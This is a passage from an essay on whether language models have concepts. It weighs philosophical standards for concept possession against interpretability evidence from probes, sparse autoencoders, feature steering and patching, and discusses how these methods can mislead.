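A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red. Robert Brandom, developing ideas from Wilfrid Sellars, used examples like this to argue that responding reliably is not enough to have a concept. A person who calls a ball red is committed to its being coloured and to its not being green all over. Other people can ask for a reason, and someone who has none may have to take the claim back. On this view, having the concept *red* means knowing in practice what calling something red commits one to, and being answerable for those commitments. This explains how a concept can be a standard that people meet or fail to meet, which reliable responses alone do not explain.

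It also seems to deny concepts to infants and other animals, who can't give reasons. That makes it hard to explain how a child acquires any concepts, since the child would have to start giving reasons before having concepts to reason with. It is also hard to decide which inferences matter. If they all do, hardly any two people share a concept. But a biologist and someone who thinks that whales are fish draw different conclusions about whales, and they can disagree about whales only if they share the concept.

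Language models might seem well placed to meet an inferential standard, because they are trained on text full of people drawing conclusions. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models learn the roles concepts play in relation to one another, and that these roles give the concepts their meaning. They pointed out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it refers to nothing. Millière and Buckner doubt that statistical connections between words amount to inferential roles, because the connections may lack normative force, so that a model may usually go from "red" to "coloured" without being required to.

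We can test part of this by challenging something a model has said. If it gives up the claim, it should also give up any claims that depended on it and keep the rest. But being answerable also requires other people to hold the speaker to what it says. A chatbot that keeps no record of yesterday's conversation can't stand by what it said then, however well it reasons today. Whether a system is answerable therefore depends on how people deploy it as well as on what it has learned.

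Donald Davidson held that to have a concept is to classify things while understanding that one may have classified them wrongly. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and then finding the pocket empty. He thought that being surprised in this way required noticing the contrast between what he had believed and how things were. The frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake, at least by the standard of what its neural state is for, but it has no idea of what a mistake is. Davidson required this understanding because a concept can be applied wrongly as well as rightly, so someone with no notion of the difference seems only to be reacting.

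Young children are a difficulty for Davidson's standard. Most children under about four fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief, yet a three-year-old who talks about dogs surely has the concept of a dog. Davidson's supporters can reply that these tests demand too much, or that understanding error comes in degrees. But if it comes in degrees, his standard no longer draws a sharp line between people and other animals.

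A model can easily write "I may be wrong" because people write it so often. Evidence that it understands error would have to come from what it does, such as expressing doubt mainly where it tends to make mistakes, or finding a mistake in its own reasoning. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cites experiments that distinguish finding an error from correcting one after someone has pointed to it. Only finding errors bears much on Davidson's standard, since a system that has to be told where it went wrong may not be checking anything.

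### Contact with the things meant

A system might do all of this in words alone, and some researchers think words can never be enough. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning a language from a dictionary written in that language, where looking up each word leads only to more words. He thought symbols have meaning for a system only if something connects them to the world, and that people being able to interpret them is not enough.

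The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns of their conversation so well that it can imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, so Bender and Koller think it couldn't connect the description to anything. They conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning either.

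Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether the octopus could represent a catapult, but they don't think its lack of direct contact settles the question. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model, so cats indirectly affect its activations. A representation also doesn't always have to be an effect of what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm that didn't cause it, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They add that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Many current models also take in images, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them.

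Philosophers called *externalists* reply differently, holding that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside their heads. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of speakers going back to when someone gave it to its bearer. People can therefore refer to someone they know little about or are largely mistaken about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this to language models in 2024, suggesting that a model's words refer if the model belongs to the right linguistic community. But Kripke also required speakers to intend to use the name as the people they got it from did, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Steffen Koch proposes that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical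 repetition can be enough.

If these answers are right, the model's sentences are about things in the world. But so are an encyclopedia's, and an encyclopedia has no concepts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald partly accept the comparison. They propose that models' outputs get their meaning from human writing, much as a library's books do. They also point out that this doesn't explain the names a model can invent for the parts of a picture it has made from keyboard characters, since no earlier speaker can have passed those names on. To explain such names, they suggest crediting the model with intentions if that best explains its behaviour.

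Butlin uses externalism to argue that chatbots can share concepts with people, as well as produce meaningful sentences. Tyler Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. The man still has the concept of arthritis, because he means by the word whatever doctors mean by it and would accept their correction. Similarly, suppose a chatbot correctly describes a tattoo as an ink mark on the skin, but applies the word to a mark made with a marker pen. If a user corrects it and it changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to people who know better, as the man in Burge's example would.

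Butlin answers the objection that a chatbot has never felt or seen anything by pointing to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but plainly understood English, including, it seems, words like "red". He acknowledges that his chatbot would be a more extreme case. Keller had touch, smell and a body, so she was much less cut off from the world. He also allows that if some concepts, such as *pain* or *red*, are available only to those who have had the experience, chatbots can't have them and might therefore lack related concepts such as *arthritis* and *rash*. Even then, he thinks a chatbot could have another concept of red that doesn't depend on the experience, and that this would probably be enough to understand the word.

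His proposal suggests a demanding test, because a model must defer to experts rather than agree with everybody. A model is not keeping its use of the word in line with expert use if it accepts a wrong correction as readily as a right one, or if it apologises for a mistake and then repeats it.

### Using a map and making one

People learn most of their concepts from others, and can use them well without being able to discover them on their own. Wu distinguishes these two abilities with an example about maps.

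Two systems have the same accurate map of six places, stored as a table that records whether a passage joins each pair. Both search the table with the same procedure, which starts from one place, checks its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. They can therefore determine whether any two places are connected and find the shortest route between them, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. They work out each answer from the map and have no stored list of answers.

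Both systems then receive reports about a different environment with the same six places. The reports show, for each of the 15 pairs of places, whether a passage connects them. One system enters the reports in a new table and can then find its way around the new environment. The other also has all the information it needs, but it keeps its old table because it has no procedure for turning reports into a map.

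Before the reports arrived, the two systems would have agreed on every connection and route in the old map, so no test of that map, however long or hard, could have distinguished them. Wu does not claim that any actual model is like the system that keeps its old map. The example shows only that a system can apply one representation perfectly without being able to acquire another. There may be other reasons to think that a particular model can do both, such as what researchers know about its mechanism.

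Wu makes the same point about categories. Suppose a device can have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which gives 16 possible devices. Two systems use the rule "trigger and charge" and can classify all 16 correctly. The category's rule then changes to one of six possibilities, and the systems receive labelled examples. The first example, a device with a gate, a shield and a charge but no trigger, is labelled as belonging to the category. This eliminates the old rule and leaves two of the six, "(trigger or gate) and charge" and "at least two of trigger, gate and charge". If a device with only a trigger and a gate is then labelled as *not* belonging, the new rule must be "(trigger or gate) and charge". A system that can reason this way will accept a device with only a gate and a charge, although it has seen no label for one. A system that can only apply rules will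 keep using "trigger and charge".

If we gave the second system the ability to read and adopt a rule, it could acquire new categories from descriptions but still not from examples. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a new game after reading the rules has learned something, but it hasn't shown that it could work out the rules by watching people play. A system that can learn from well-chosen examples may also be unable to choose them itself. Wu describes a learner that may ask for 16 labels and uses all 16 requests on the device with no parts, which fits none of the six rules.

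A system can have a concept without having discovered it. Most people could not have discovered that whales are mammals, but they still have the concept *mammal*. However, when someone reports that a model has learned a concept, what we can conclude depends on how the model learned it. It may have picked the concept up in training, read a definition in the prompt or inferred it from a few examples, and these are evidence of different abilities.

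Most of the tests below examine how a system uses a concept it already has, so a system could pass them without being able to form a new one. A follower of Aquinas would also require immateriality, which no test of ability could check for.

| Standard | Required ability | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tracking (Dretske, Millikan, Fodor) | Respond to a kind of thing through a state that guides behaviour and can be mistaken | Vary the irrelevant features of examples; alter the state and see whether behaviour changes to match |
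| Free recombination (Evans) | Combine any known subject with any known property | Leave some combinations out of training and present them later |
| Independence from the stimulus (Camp) | Use the concept when nothing present matches it | Set a problem that needs the concept without naming it or showing an example |
| Answerable inference (Sellars, Brandom) | Draw consequences, give reasons and withdraw claims | Challenge a claim and check which other claims change with it |
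| Grasp of error (Davidson) | Understand that one's own classification may be wrong | Ask for a review of earlier answers without saying where the mistakes are |
| Contact through perception or action (Harnad, Bender and Koller) | Connect words with things outside language | Ask the system to pick out or handle unfamiliar objects that fit a description |
| Contact through a community (Burge, Butlin) | Keep one's use of a word in line with expert use | Offer right and wrong corrections and check later uses |

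## What have researchers found inside language models?

A state inside a machine stands for triangles in general only if it carries information about triangles and guides what the machine does next. Researchers can check both conditions far more thoroughly in a language model than in a brain, because they can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same sentence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), draws on this research, called mechanistic interpretability, to argue that language models have a kind of conceptual understanding. The research relies mainly on probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions, which support conclusions of different strength.

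### Reading a property with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To test whether a layer distinguishes triangles from squares, they run the model on many sentences about each shape and record the layer's activations. They then look for weights, one for each activation, that make the weighted sum high for triangle sentences and low for square sentences. If the same weights also separate sentences the probe wasn't trained on, the layer carries information about which shape a sentence mentions.

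A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. It may not even show that the distinction is important in the model, because a weighted sum of many activations can pick out almost any grouping. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, demonstrated this with a small network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a decoder (the neuroscientists' word for a probe) could recover each split almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. For instance, it could separate 1, 2, 5 and 8 from 3, 4, 6 and 7, although nobody had trained the network to make that distinction.

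A failed probe is not conclusive either. The usual kind detects only properties that a weighted sum of the network's activations can extract, and a network could store a property in a more complicated way.

### Training in one condition and testing in another

Bernardi and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They train a decoder to read a property under some conditions, then test it under conditions it has not encountered. If it succeeds more often than it would with each condition's activations placed at a random point, they say that the network or brain represents the property in an *abstract format*.

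Suppose a model reads the English words "square" and "triangle" and their German translations, "Quadrat" and "Dreieck", and one of its layers has two activations. We train a decoder on the English words alone. The simplest boundary runs halfway between the points for the two English words, at right angles to the line joining them. With the invented figures below, the decoder doubles the first activation, adds the second, and outputs "triangle" if the total is above 5.5.

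| Word | Layer A | Total | Layer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| triangle | (3, 2) | 8 | (3, 2) | 8 |
| Quadrat | (0, 3) | 3 | (4, 0) | 8 |
| Dreieck | (2, 4) | 8 | (3, 5) | 11 |

In layer A, the decoder classifies both German words correctly. In layer B, it misclassifies "Quadrat" as a triangle, so it gets one of the two words right, no better than guessing. Training on German and testing on English gives the same scores. An ordinary probe trained on all four words would still classify them all correctly in layer B, because the second activation is above 1.5 for both triangles and below it for both squares. Both layers therefore carry information about shape, but only layer A represents it the same way in both languages.

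Layer A also keeps the information about language. If we double the second activation and subtract the first, we get 1 for both English words and 6 for both German ones. So neither activation represents shape alone, and the layer has discarded nothing. Locke described abstraction as dropping whatever differs between particulars. Layer A is closer to what Boethius described, since a later layer could use the shape without using the language, even though both are present.

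Bernardi and colleagues developed the test for brains. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys trained to respond to four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed without warning. No single image revealed which set of rules, or context, was in force, so the monkeys had to keep track of it. Just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions it had not been trained on did no better than chance. So at that moment the area held information about the context, but not in an abstract format.

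The format also seems to matter for behaviour. Before trials that the monkeys got wrong, the cross-condition scores for context were lower in all three recorded brain areas, while the ordinary scores did not differ significantly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the stricter test measures something the animals depend on. Of the 35 groupings in the digit network, the test picked out only the two that the network had learned to report, odd against even and large against small.

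A property counts as abstract by this measure only across the conditions researchers have tested. A decoder trained on English that also works on German might still fail on drawings.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already thought of. To discover other properties that a model represents, they need a way to break its activations into parts.

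Researchers can seldom find a concept by looking at a single neuron, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other than it has dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the overlaps do little harm because any one text involves only a few features.

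A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It spreads a layer's activations over a much larger set of units, then rebuilds the original activations from them. Training penalises activity in these units, so most stay near zero for any given text. Researchers then name a unit based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Suppose an autoencoder has three features for describing two activations: "triangle" is the direction (1, 0), "red" is (0, 1) and "warning sign" is (0.6, 0.8). If a sentence produces the activations (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder could rebuild them as 1.2 of "triangle" plus 1.6 of "red", a total activity of 2.8, or as 2 of "warning sign" alone. The penalty favours "warning sign" because the total activity is lower. This description with fewer parts may match how the model uses the activations, but the model's later layers might instead treat them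 as a triangle and a colour.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features or partly create them. The results are therefore best treated as a list of candidate features.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to interventions

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. The best-known candidate for a concept is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of it.

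The team tested the feature's *sensitivity* by checking whether it became active whenever the bridge came up. It responded to the name and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages, and to photographs. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have responded to all of these too, so the team also tested *specificity* by checking whether anything else activated the feature as strongly. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks produced weaker activity.

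The remaining test was an *intervention*, changing activations during a run to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude then brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of saying that it had none.

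Intervening on a feature provides evidence that the model uses it, which a probe or an autoencoder can't provide. If changing the feature changes what the model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature is more than a by-product. But setting it to ten times its normal maximum takes the model far outside its usual operating range. The result shows that the feature can control the output, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco.

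The bridge is also a particular, so its feature groups many descriptions of one thing rather than many things of one kind. Another feature from the same model, which the team labelled "transit infrastructure", is closer to a universal because it responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. In 2025 a different group found a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to code that draws eyes. These examples have very little in common as strings of characters.

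Later interventions were subtler than forcing a feature to an extreme. Researchers may copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, which they call *patching*, or exchange one feature for another. The best of these experiments predict a particular new answer, the one that would be correct if the model had been dealing with a different thing. The model is much less likely to give that answer by accident than to start producing nonsense. Almost any rough interference will make a model worse, and nonsense output doesn't show what the model has lost.

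### "Small", "large" and "opposite" in three languages

In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace which features influenced which, and ran experiments in which they exchanged some features for others. They found one group of features for the word "small", another for finding an opposite, and a third for the language of the sentence. The features for "small" and "opposite" were largely the same in all three languages, and together they led to features for "large". The language features then helped determine whether the model wrote "large", "grand" or "大".

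If this description is right, researchers should be able to change each part without disturbing the others. The team first replaced the "opposite" features with synonym features taken from an English sentence, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. Next they replaced the "small" features with features for "hot", again taken from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Finally, they replaced the language features, and the model gave the same answer in another language.

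These exchanges resemble Bernardi's test because the researchers identified a feature in English and tried it in French and Chinese, as one might train a decoder on "triangle" and then test it on "Dreieck". But here the model's own later layers also had to use what was carried over. That is better evidence of a general state than any decoder's score, because it shows that the French and Chinese computations can run on a state taken from an English one.

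The result has weaknesses. To turn opposites into synonyms, the team had to add the new features at six times their natural strength, though the answer began to change at about four times in every language. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three sentences, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three of their simplified diagrams. The shared "large" features were also often connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

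To see how common such sharing is, the team compared the features active for paragraphs with those active for their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

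Researchers outside Anthropic have found much the same division between shared and language-specific processing. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), a team trained its own models on different mixtures of languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. Using different models makes this a useful check on Anthropic's work, but the team used the same kind of tracing tool, so its results could contain the same errors. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines models' tendency to slip into another language halfway through an answer. It identifies one process that maintains the intended language and another that represents the meaning. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes experiments in which researchers switched neurons off. Across successive generations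 of models, the share of neurons used for several languages has grown, and switching those neurons off has become disproportionately damaging.

### Patterns made of arbitrary words

Features for "small" or "eye" could still depend on which words appear together in the training text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a task where those associations don't help. They gave the model two sequences that followed the same rule and an unfinished third, all made of items drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Under the rule ABA, the last item repeats the first, as in "cat map cat". Under ABB, it repeats the second, as in "map cat cat". The model completed 95 per cent of the sequences correctly.

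Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages, each carried out by a group of *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to a later one.

1. In the early layers, heads compare the items in each example and mark the last one by the position of the item it matches. The "cat" that ends "cat map cat" is marked as a repeat of the first item, and nothing in the mark concerns cats.
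2. In the middle layers, other heads find these marks in the two complete examples and predict that the missing item will have the same mark.
3. In the later layers, a further group looks up which word is in that position in the unfinished sequence and supplies it as the answer.

The researchers tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. One run follows the ABA rule. It contains "cat map cat" and ends with "sun pen", so the right answer is "sun". The other follows the ABB rule. It contains "map cat cat" and ends with "pen sun", so the right answer is again "sun". If the activations copied from the ABB run into the ABA run carry the *word*, the model should still answer "sun". If they carry the *rule*, it should repeat the second item of "sun pen" and answer "pen", which was not the right answer in either run.

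Patching had the effect expected of a rule at the last item of each example in the early layers and at the end of the whole sequence in the middle layers. When the rule stayed the same and only the last two words changed places, patching had its effect in later layers, where the third group of heads should be looking up the word. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of heads in the early and middle groups were alike when words played the same role, even if the words differed, while outputs in the last group were alike when the words were the same.

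This experiment bears on Geach's objection that no shared appearance could give anyone the concept "not". Sequences such as "cat map cat" and "sun pen sun" don't look alike or have a word in common either, but they share a relation between their parts. The model has an internal state for that relation, and the state controls its answers. But the experiment covers only two rules in one model, and the state may be only a pointer to the first or second place in the sequence, whereas someone who has the concept of sameness can also apply it to colours, prices and arguments.

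*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) extends the work by training small networks from scratch on a similar task. When the training data had a small vocabulary and few rules, the networks first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Researchers call this kind of delayed change *grokking*, a term normally used when a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to handle new ones. The emergence of these mechanisms did not depend on biases built into the network's design. This counts against the old view that human-like abstraction needs built-in machinery for symbols, at least for tasks this simple.

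### Words the model has not written

The most extensive recent study, also from Anthropic, is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Gurnee and colleagues. They looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models that are available for the model to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how a slight change to a layer's activations would alter the chance of the model producing that token, either immediately or later, and averaged these effects over a thousand texts. The result, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, gives each token a direction in the layer. To read a layer, researchers list the tokens whose directions score highest against its activations.

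The model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that also had an unstated intermediate step, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fit the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

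The model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs. Exchanging the animals had to happen earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, by a median of about 17 per cent. If the direction for "ant" simply had a little "6" mixed into it, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

Another experiment comes close to Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to combine any known subject with any known property. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. They made the same exchange each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. One state can therefore serve as the subject of several thoughts, or at least of several completions. However, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength.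 Countries did best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original word had registered only weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may be poor at detecting them.

The study also found that most of what a probe picked up played little direct part in reaching the answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken middle step by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. They then split the probe's direction into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part in words typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the part in words fixed.

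The most interesting result for the dispute over concepts comes from tests on a passage in Spanish. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "Spanish", but after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it answered "French". The same change switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The state that keeps the model writing in Spanish must therefore be separate from the one it uses to answer questions about Spanish.

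A state that only keeps sentences in Spanish is like a listener's ability to tell /r/ from /l/, which doesn't require a concept of either sound. The state that leads to "Hugo" in one sentence and to "franc" in another that asks about money comes much closer to what philosophers expect of a concept.

Removing the ten strongest directions of this kind at each token also affected some tasks more than others. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage, but its score on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero when the team removed the directions across enough layers. Its score on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Written steps seem to compensate in part for the loss of the unspoken words, much as the extra memory does in Quilty-Dunn's example.

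The lens finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and it does so by detecting the model's readiness to produce that token. The spider experiment is a good reply to the objection that the lens therefore detects words rather than concepts. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model led it to write "6", the number of legs an ant has, and not the word "ant".

Outside experts have begun to scrutinize this work, partly at Anthropic's request. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited. Two of the respondents, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the work was still changing in May and June, partly in answer to their questions. Their exchange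 with the team is closer to peer review than to replication. Gurnee and colleagues, who conducted the study, take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Do features amount to concepts?

Beckmann and Queloz think findings like these show conceptual understanding. They start from the idea, common in the theory of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. A concept connects the many ways a thing or property can appear by bringing them under one representation. They argue that a feature does this too when it responds to all of a bridge's name, description and photograph. They distinguish this from two more advanced kinds of understanding, which are connecting features into facts and finding the principle behind many facts.

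They consider the objection that any system which predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with what the text is about, and that correlating with the bridge doesn't make a variable about the bridge. They answer that the feature must also play a causal part in the model's success, as steering suggests it does, and that there must be a difference between correct and incorrect uses of it. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they think training can supply that difference by giving a state the function of representing something.

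The factory tile sorter is a problem for this argument because its wire seems to satisfy the same conditions. Beckmann and Queloz could accept that the sorter has a very small amount of conceptual understanding, or they could add that a feature must be able to combine with many others, as attention allows in a transformer. The second answer is better, and the "France" and "China" experiment is the kind of evidence required to support it. The added requirement also makes the claim harder to establish, since a feature that passed the tests of sensitivity, specificity and steering might still fail to combine with others.

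The findings are strong evidence against the view that language models only tally which words follow which, but they do much less to settle disputes between philosophers. Davidson would ask whether the model understood that it might be wrong about spiders, and Brandom would ask whether it could be held to what it had said. The experiments with features answer neither question. Followers of Aquinas and Ross can accept every measurement, because their arguments apply to any physical state, whatever it does.

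Beckmann and Queloz qualify their claim by noting that models also recite memorised passages, rely on common sequences of words and use rough rules of thumb, and that these continue to operate alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Addition, for example, seems to involve several mechanisms at once. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task, instead of whether models in general understand. Claude, for instance, uses one state to name Spanish when somebody asks what the language is and a different state to keep the next sentence in Spanish.

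## When is an apparent concept produced by the method of looking?

Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained networks, and many interventions begin with a search for the activations that have the largest effect. Any of these methods can therefore create part of the pattern it seems to find. Researchers have exposed such errors by applying the methods where there was no concept to find, or by testing an apparent concept on cases unlike those where they found it.

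### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Suppose a probe can predict from a model's activations whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or something else. The model may distinguish nouns from verbs, or its activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "cat" is a noun.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell whether a probe has found a concept in a language model or has learned it independently. In a *control task*, each word gets one of 45 grammatical labels at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the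 random ones. They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the largest could have got most of its score by memorising. A second task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically. There, the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons did slightly better on random rules (93.0 per cent) than on real grammar (92.3 per cent).

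Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have been more accurate only because it made individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for the probe's effort as well as its accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes only from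 the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model for labels, got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right, even though other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. Activations that identify words clearly may make any word-by-word rule easier to learn, even a random one.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the shortcuts available to a particular probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control,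 by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is reasonable, but the model may still not use the property.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no concepts. If a sparse autoencoder finds features in it that are as convincing as those it finds in a trained network, then such features are weak evidence that the trained network has concepts.

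Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had randomised. For 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, another language model described what activated the feature, then used that description to judge which marked words actually activated it. The smallest randomised models scored relatively low, but among larger models, the randomised and trained versions often had similar scores.

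Even a network with random weights starts from the same vector each time the word "cat" appears, so one of its features can respond to "cat" and be described accurately. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance.

The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. In the randomised networks, features at every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represented more general things. But the spread was also wide in the model with new random vectors, so a wide spread alone is not evidence of abstraction.

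A good score on such a test therefore shows that a description fits a feature, which may respond to just a single word. This doesn't explain away the feature for eyes, because there is no reason to expect random weights to make a typed face and drawing code activate the same feature. Heap and colleagues accept that some features clearly come from learning. They recommend that researchers routinely compare results with a randomised network and measure how abstract a feature is.

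Features can also depend on chance in the autoencoder's training. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites large comparisons in which only a fraction of features reappeared after researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Those that reappeared were mostly among the features that mattered most to how the model worked. A feature that appears only once may still describe something real, but it is poor evidence that the model itself divides things up that way.

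### A general feature with missing instances

Many words start with S, and anyone can check which ones do. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used first letters to test autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature in an early layer seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a feature responds to every S word and to nothing else. But the feature did not respond to "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could identify the word's first letter from the same activations.

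A different feature responded to "short" instead. Its direction shared a small component with "starts with S", and it was active enough on this word for that component to have about its normal effect. Switching this feature off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, but made little difference if the researchers had first removed the shared component. They call this *absorption*, because the narrower feature now has the effect that the general one would normally have.

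The penalty on activity explains this, just as it favoured "warning sign" over "triangle" plus "red" in the earlier example. One feature that represents both "short" and "starts with S" needs less total activity than two separate features. So the autoencoder learns the combined feature and leaves the general "starts with S" feature off for "short", but still uses the general feature for S words that have no feature of their own.

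Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the autoencoder learned a version of the general feature that switched off whenever the narrower one was present.

This matters for anything we might call a universal, because universals often have narrower kinds under them. For example, every right-angled triangle is a triangle, so an autoencoder could learn one feature for right-angled triangles and another for all other triangles. The texts that activated the second feature most strongly would all be about triangles, so a researcher who named it from them would call it "triangle", even though it didn't respond to right-angled ones.

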